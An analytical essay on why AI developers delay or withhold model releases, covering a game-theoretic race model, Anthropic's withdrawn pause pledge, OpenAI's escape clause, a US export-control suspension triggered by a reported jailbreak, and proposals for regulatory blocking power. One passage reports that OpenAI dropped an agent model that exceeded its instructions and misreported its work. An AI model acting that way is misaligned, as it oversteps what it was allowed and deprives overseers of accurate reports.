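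Qi's model fits the holds of 2026 imperfectly. Qi assumes that more development makes an AI model both more valuable and safer. During a hold, the product is already finished, and the extra weeks mainly improve safeguards that many customers would rather do without. The developer therefore gains less by waiting than Qi's model implies, and is more tempted to release. But Qi's developers each release only once, whereas real ones release every few months, which should make being first matter less. Yeni Şafak notes that no paid offering from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has led the market for long. Being first may raise revenue for a quarter, but it probably doesn't secure a permanent share of the market.

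### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Developers could avoid the race by committing in advance to release later. In Qi's model, such voluntary commitments can hold if competitors can see them and detect cheating.

Anthropic made the best-known commitment of this kind. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's original policy, which said that its system of safety levels "implicitly" required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer contains the pledge. Firstpost reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that restraint by one company "wouldn't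 actually help anyone" if the others carried on.

The new version contains safety recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of Anthropic's own goals, and published risk reports that outsiders may review. It also has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", which Anthropic kept in version 3.4 in July. The news outlet Transformer reported in February that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

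Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than many people thought. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by someone who pushed for the change, points out that earlier versions of the policy warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The writer accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing even if other developers didn't.

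OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has included a similar escape clause since April 2025. If another developer releases a model with a High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would add little to the overall risk. It also has to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

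These clauses make some sense for misuse, since criminals could already get the same help elsewhere, but much less for the other dangers. A competitor's careless release doesn't make it safer for Anthropic to leave its weights poorly protected, or for OpenAI to run an unreliable agent on its own systems. The clauses could also gradually weaken standards, because if every developer only had to be slightly more careful than the least careful one, the least careful one would set the standard for all.

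Version 3.0 took effect on the day that Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The timing may be a coincidence, but the company held the model back after withdrawing its general promise to do so, and according to the model's system card, the policy didn't require the hold. A supporter of the new policy could say this shows that the pledge was unnecessary. ARI, a US policy group, calls the hold responsible but voluntary, and warns that little would compel the next developer to show the same restraint. Written rules don't always help either. ARI mentions an allegation that OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex "high" for cybersecurity risk and then released it without some of the safeguards that, critics argued, the rating required.

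### What developers gave up

Developers have held models back at real cost, although most of the holds were short. In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series Dario Amodei Anthropic*, Amodei says that Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by about six months because it wasn't sure the model was safe. The company had no product at the time, and so no sales to lose, but it gave up the chance to enter the market earlier.

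Anthropic was under greater pressure by February 2025, when its safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready for release, might help someone make biological weapons. Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, and competitors were preparing their own models. He ordered more tests, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which cites a Bloomberg report. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less powerful than it had feared and released it. Amodei still described the short delay as painful.

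Holding back Mythos cost Anthropic more. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI criticised Anthropic's handling of a leaked draft AI bill. Amodei replied by listing nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially but made AI safer. Constantin reports that one was to keep its Mythos-class models from general release between February and June. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," Amodei wrote.

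His claim is plausible, though he was defending his company. When the hold began, no competitor had released a model with comparable hacking ability. By 23 April, OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5, which did about as well as Anthropic's model on one of the UK government's simulated attacks. Anthropic could have sold its model with little competition during those eight weeks.

The loss from holding back Mythos Preview isn't visible in Anthropic's sales. Revenue grew by 145 percent in the second quarter of 2026, and the hold covered most of that quarter. *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) gives $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, so quarterly revenue must have risen from about $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion. It might have risen further if Mythos Preview had been on general sale. But a company growing that fast can absorb lost sales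 more easily than one whose sales are flat.

OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra came at a worse moment commercially. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier, and thezvi considered it clearly the best model available. OpenAI went without its planned reply for seven weeks. It still had new products, since GPT-6 Astra had come out that month and, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the company had unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes after Opus 5.5. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to drop the model, because customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. This means *s* in the earlier formula was high, so the case is weaker evidence that a company will give up money to protect strangers.

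Anthropic's pause in November also left it with recent models to sell, since it had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before it disclosed the pause. But its competitor Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei called the separate six-week delay in training "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart; six weeks is about half of a three-month lead.

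In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors that didn't adopt them. After reading the prospectus in October, thezvi concluded that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. That seems to have been slightly too pessimistic, since Anthropic took the November steps without waiting for anyone else. No company has yet faced the hardest case, in which it holds back its main product for many months while a competitor takes its customers.

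### What the rise in Anthropic's shares shows

Anthropic's shares rose after the November announcement. Nolan reported that they were up about 7 percent when the market opened on 30 November, and the Associated Press reported that they closed up 15.9 percent, at $106.45. If holding models back reliably made a company more valuable, developers would need much less persuading to do it.

One day's price can't establish that. To measure the effect of an announcement, economists estimate how the shares would have moved without it and compare this with what happened. That estimate requires a long record of prices, and Anthropic had been on the stock market for only 11 days. Newly listed shares can also move sharply for reasons unrelated to the announcement.

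Other events could have moved the price that day. Tech Trenches says that MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global stock indexes at the close of trading, which would have forced investment funds that copy those indexes to buy the shares. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to break encryption with AI, though some experts doubted them. And the training delay had been public since the prospectus disclosed it five weeks earlier.

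In the essay, Amodei disclosed the pause in releases but also proposed a law that would slow Anthropic's competitors. Investors may have liked the proposal more than they disliked the pause. Some may have believed that a reputation for safety attracts customers, and others may have thought six weeks too short to matter. The price would have gone up in any of these cases.

### Why outsiders can't check a delay

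Measuring a delay requires knowing when something happened and when it would otherwise have happened. Outsiders often know only the first date, and for Anthropic's next training run they will know neither unless the company tells them.

Freedom Bunker quotes a critic on X who wrote that Anthropic had missed its schedule by six weeks and then presented the delay as moral restraint. The prospectus makes it likely that the company did move a date, but even a true statement about the move would not establish the reason for it. Large engineering projects often run late. If the security work took longer than planned, the delay could be both an ordinary overrun and a decision to put safety first.

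Some holds are easier to check than others. Outside partners were using Mythos Preview from April, two months before Fable 5 came out, so they could confirm that it existed and worked. OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, but the planned October launch was known mainly through the *Wall Street Journal*. Customers and journalists have nothing to examine when a developer postpones a training run.

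A company could give its schedule to an outside evaluator in advance. The evaluator could then use computing records to see when the training run began, since a large run occupies many chips. METR had people inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, so this kind of access is possible. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and the public would probably have to rely on the evaluator's summary here too.

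A schedule filed in advance would also be easy to manipulate. A company that meant to start in January could file a November date, start in January as planned, and take credit for waiting. It would be better to check whether the safeguards are ready before the run or the release goes ahead, because nobody would need to know the original date. Competitors could also use such checks. Qi's developers cooperate only if they can detect cheating, and a company can't match a competitor's restraint if it can't tell restraint from an ordinary delay.

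### The government's order on Claude Fable

A government can make a company hold back a model even when the company would lose money by doing so. The United States did this to Anthropic in June 2026, three days after the company released Fable 5.

The order came from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the country as an export. The bureau told Anthropic to block every foreign national, including those it employed, from Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Thubron reports in *White House warms to Anthropic after replacing "weirdo" Dario Amodei in talks* that Anthropic said it had 90 minutes to act and that the order gave no details of the security concern. The company took both models offline for everyone while it worked out how to comply.

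The immediate cause was a reported jailbreak, meaning a way around the model's safeguards. *A warning from Amazon reportedly led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive raised the alarm with the administration. Officials were already unhappy with Anthropic. *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust — and then its flagship product*, in The Spokesman-Review, cites two officials who said the government had approved 111 organisations for early access to Mythos and later learned that about 50 more had received it. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. The officials said Anthropic took days to identify the new recipients. A person close to Anthropic denied that it had withheld the South Korean company's name.

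Before lifting the controls, the officials wanted a full account of who had received Mythos and stronger protection against jailbreaks on Fable. Anthropic first restored limited access, with checks on users' nationality. The suspension lasted almost three weeks in all. Legion LegalTech, a start-up that relied on Fable 5, sued the government, saying some of its Canadian developers remained cut off even after limited access returned.

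Commercially, the order amounted to holding the model back, because Anthropic lost the sales whether or not it agreed with the reasons. That gave the company a strong motive to improve its safeguards. But export law was a poor tool for the job, because the order restricted users by nationality and a jailbreak works for anyone who knows it. As written, the order barred Anthropic's foreign safety researchers from using the model but would have let an American criminal continue.

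The order also depended on a tip from Amazon, which was unusually well placed to find the flaw and be believed because it is a shareholder in Anthropic and also its supplier and reseller. Another developer might have a model with the same weakness but no such partner to report it. Because the dispute was partly about whether officials trusted one company, a competitor couldn't easily tell from it what standard its own models had to meet.

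### Giving an agency the power to block a model

Amodei has asked for a more regular power to stop dangerous models, but the details of his proposal have changed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* describes the first version, from June. Tech Trenches compares the November version with a draft bill that leaked in October and that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress.

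| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay, June 2026 | The government, before or after release | The model fails to meet high safety standards in compulsory tests |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | An imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
| Amodei's essay, November 2026 | A government agency, before training or release | The model passes a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security |

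The draft bill is by far the weakest. It would have required the government to convince a judge that a disaster was imminent, and it is hard to see how officials could have done that for Mythos Preview in April, before anyone had used the model in an attack. Under the November proposal, a model above the threshold stays unreleased until its safeguards catch up, so a hold is the normal outcome. Tech Trenches trusts the leaked bill more as a guide to what Anthropic wants, because the company wrote it for legislators rather than the public. That is a reasonable suspicion, but the essay came later and may reflect a change of mind.

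Qi's model gives some support for requiring AI models to meet a minimum standard of quality before release. Under such a rule, developers gain nothing by releasing early, and a well-chosen standard can produce the best release date for society. A tax equal to the harm is less effective because it makes developers pay for the damage but leaves the reward for being first.

A fixed waiting period does worst of all in the model. Suppose developers must declare an AI model finished, then wait three months to release it without improving it. They respond by declaring it finished three months sooner. With the 60 percent first-mover share used earlier, the first release still comes at 8.6 months, but quality falls from 51 percent of the maximum to 37 percent. This result depends entirely on the ban on improvements. A developer that spends the wait building classifiers would release a safer model.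 The result also doesn't apply directly to Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, which restricts the use of a new model in research, not its release.

A standard works only if somebody can define it. Qi notes that the bodies writing technical standards for the EU's AI Act have repeatedly missed their deadlines, and that a standard nobody can state precisely may simply act as a delay. ARI suggests requiring developers to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Aviation and the energy industry already use safety cases. The developer would have to show that its model is safe, and independent reviewers would only have to find the weak points in the argument. But thezvi notes that the major companies already test their models and use outside testers, and doubts that making such testing compulsory would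 achieve much unless a bad result had consequences.

Regulation also has incentive problems. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, told critics of AI companies to look at the regulator too. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects large companies to write the rules and use them to keep out smaller ones. Tech Trenches similarly argues that a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford testing and evaluators far more easily than a newcomer can.

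Anthropic's interest in such a law doesn't show that the law is a bad idea. In Qi's model, both developers would like to wait longer, but neither dares to while the other is free to go first. A company in that position would sincerely want a rule that bound everyone. A company that wanted to slow its competitors would also want one, and would say much the same things in public, so it is better to judge the rule by its content than by the company's motive. A capability threshold would be hard to explain as a trick to gain an advantage if it applied equally to Anthropic's own models and Anthropic didn't control the regulator.

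An American law would still not cover foreign developers. Freedom Bunker reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model published on 4 November, came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one general index. If a comparable open-weight model also had dangerous abilities, blocking an American one would do little to prevent misuse.

Congress might not grant the power. The November essay named no bill or sponsor for the proposed limit on using new models to build their successors. In September, President Trump dismissed Amodei's call for a slower pace, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".
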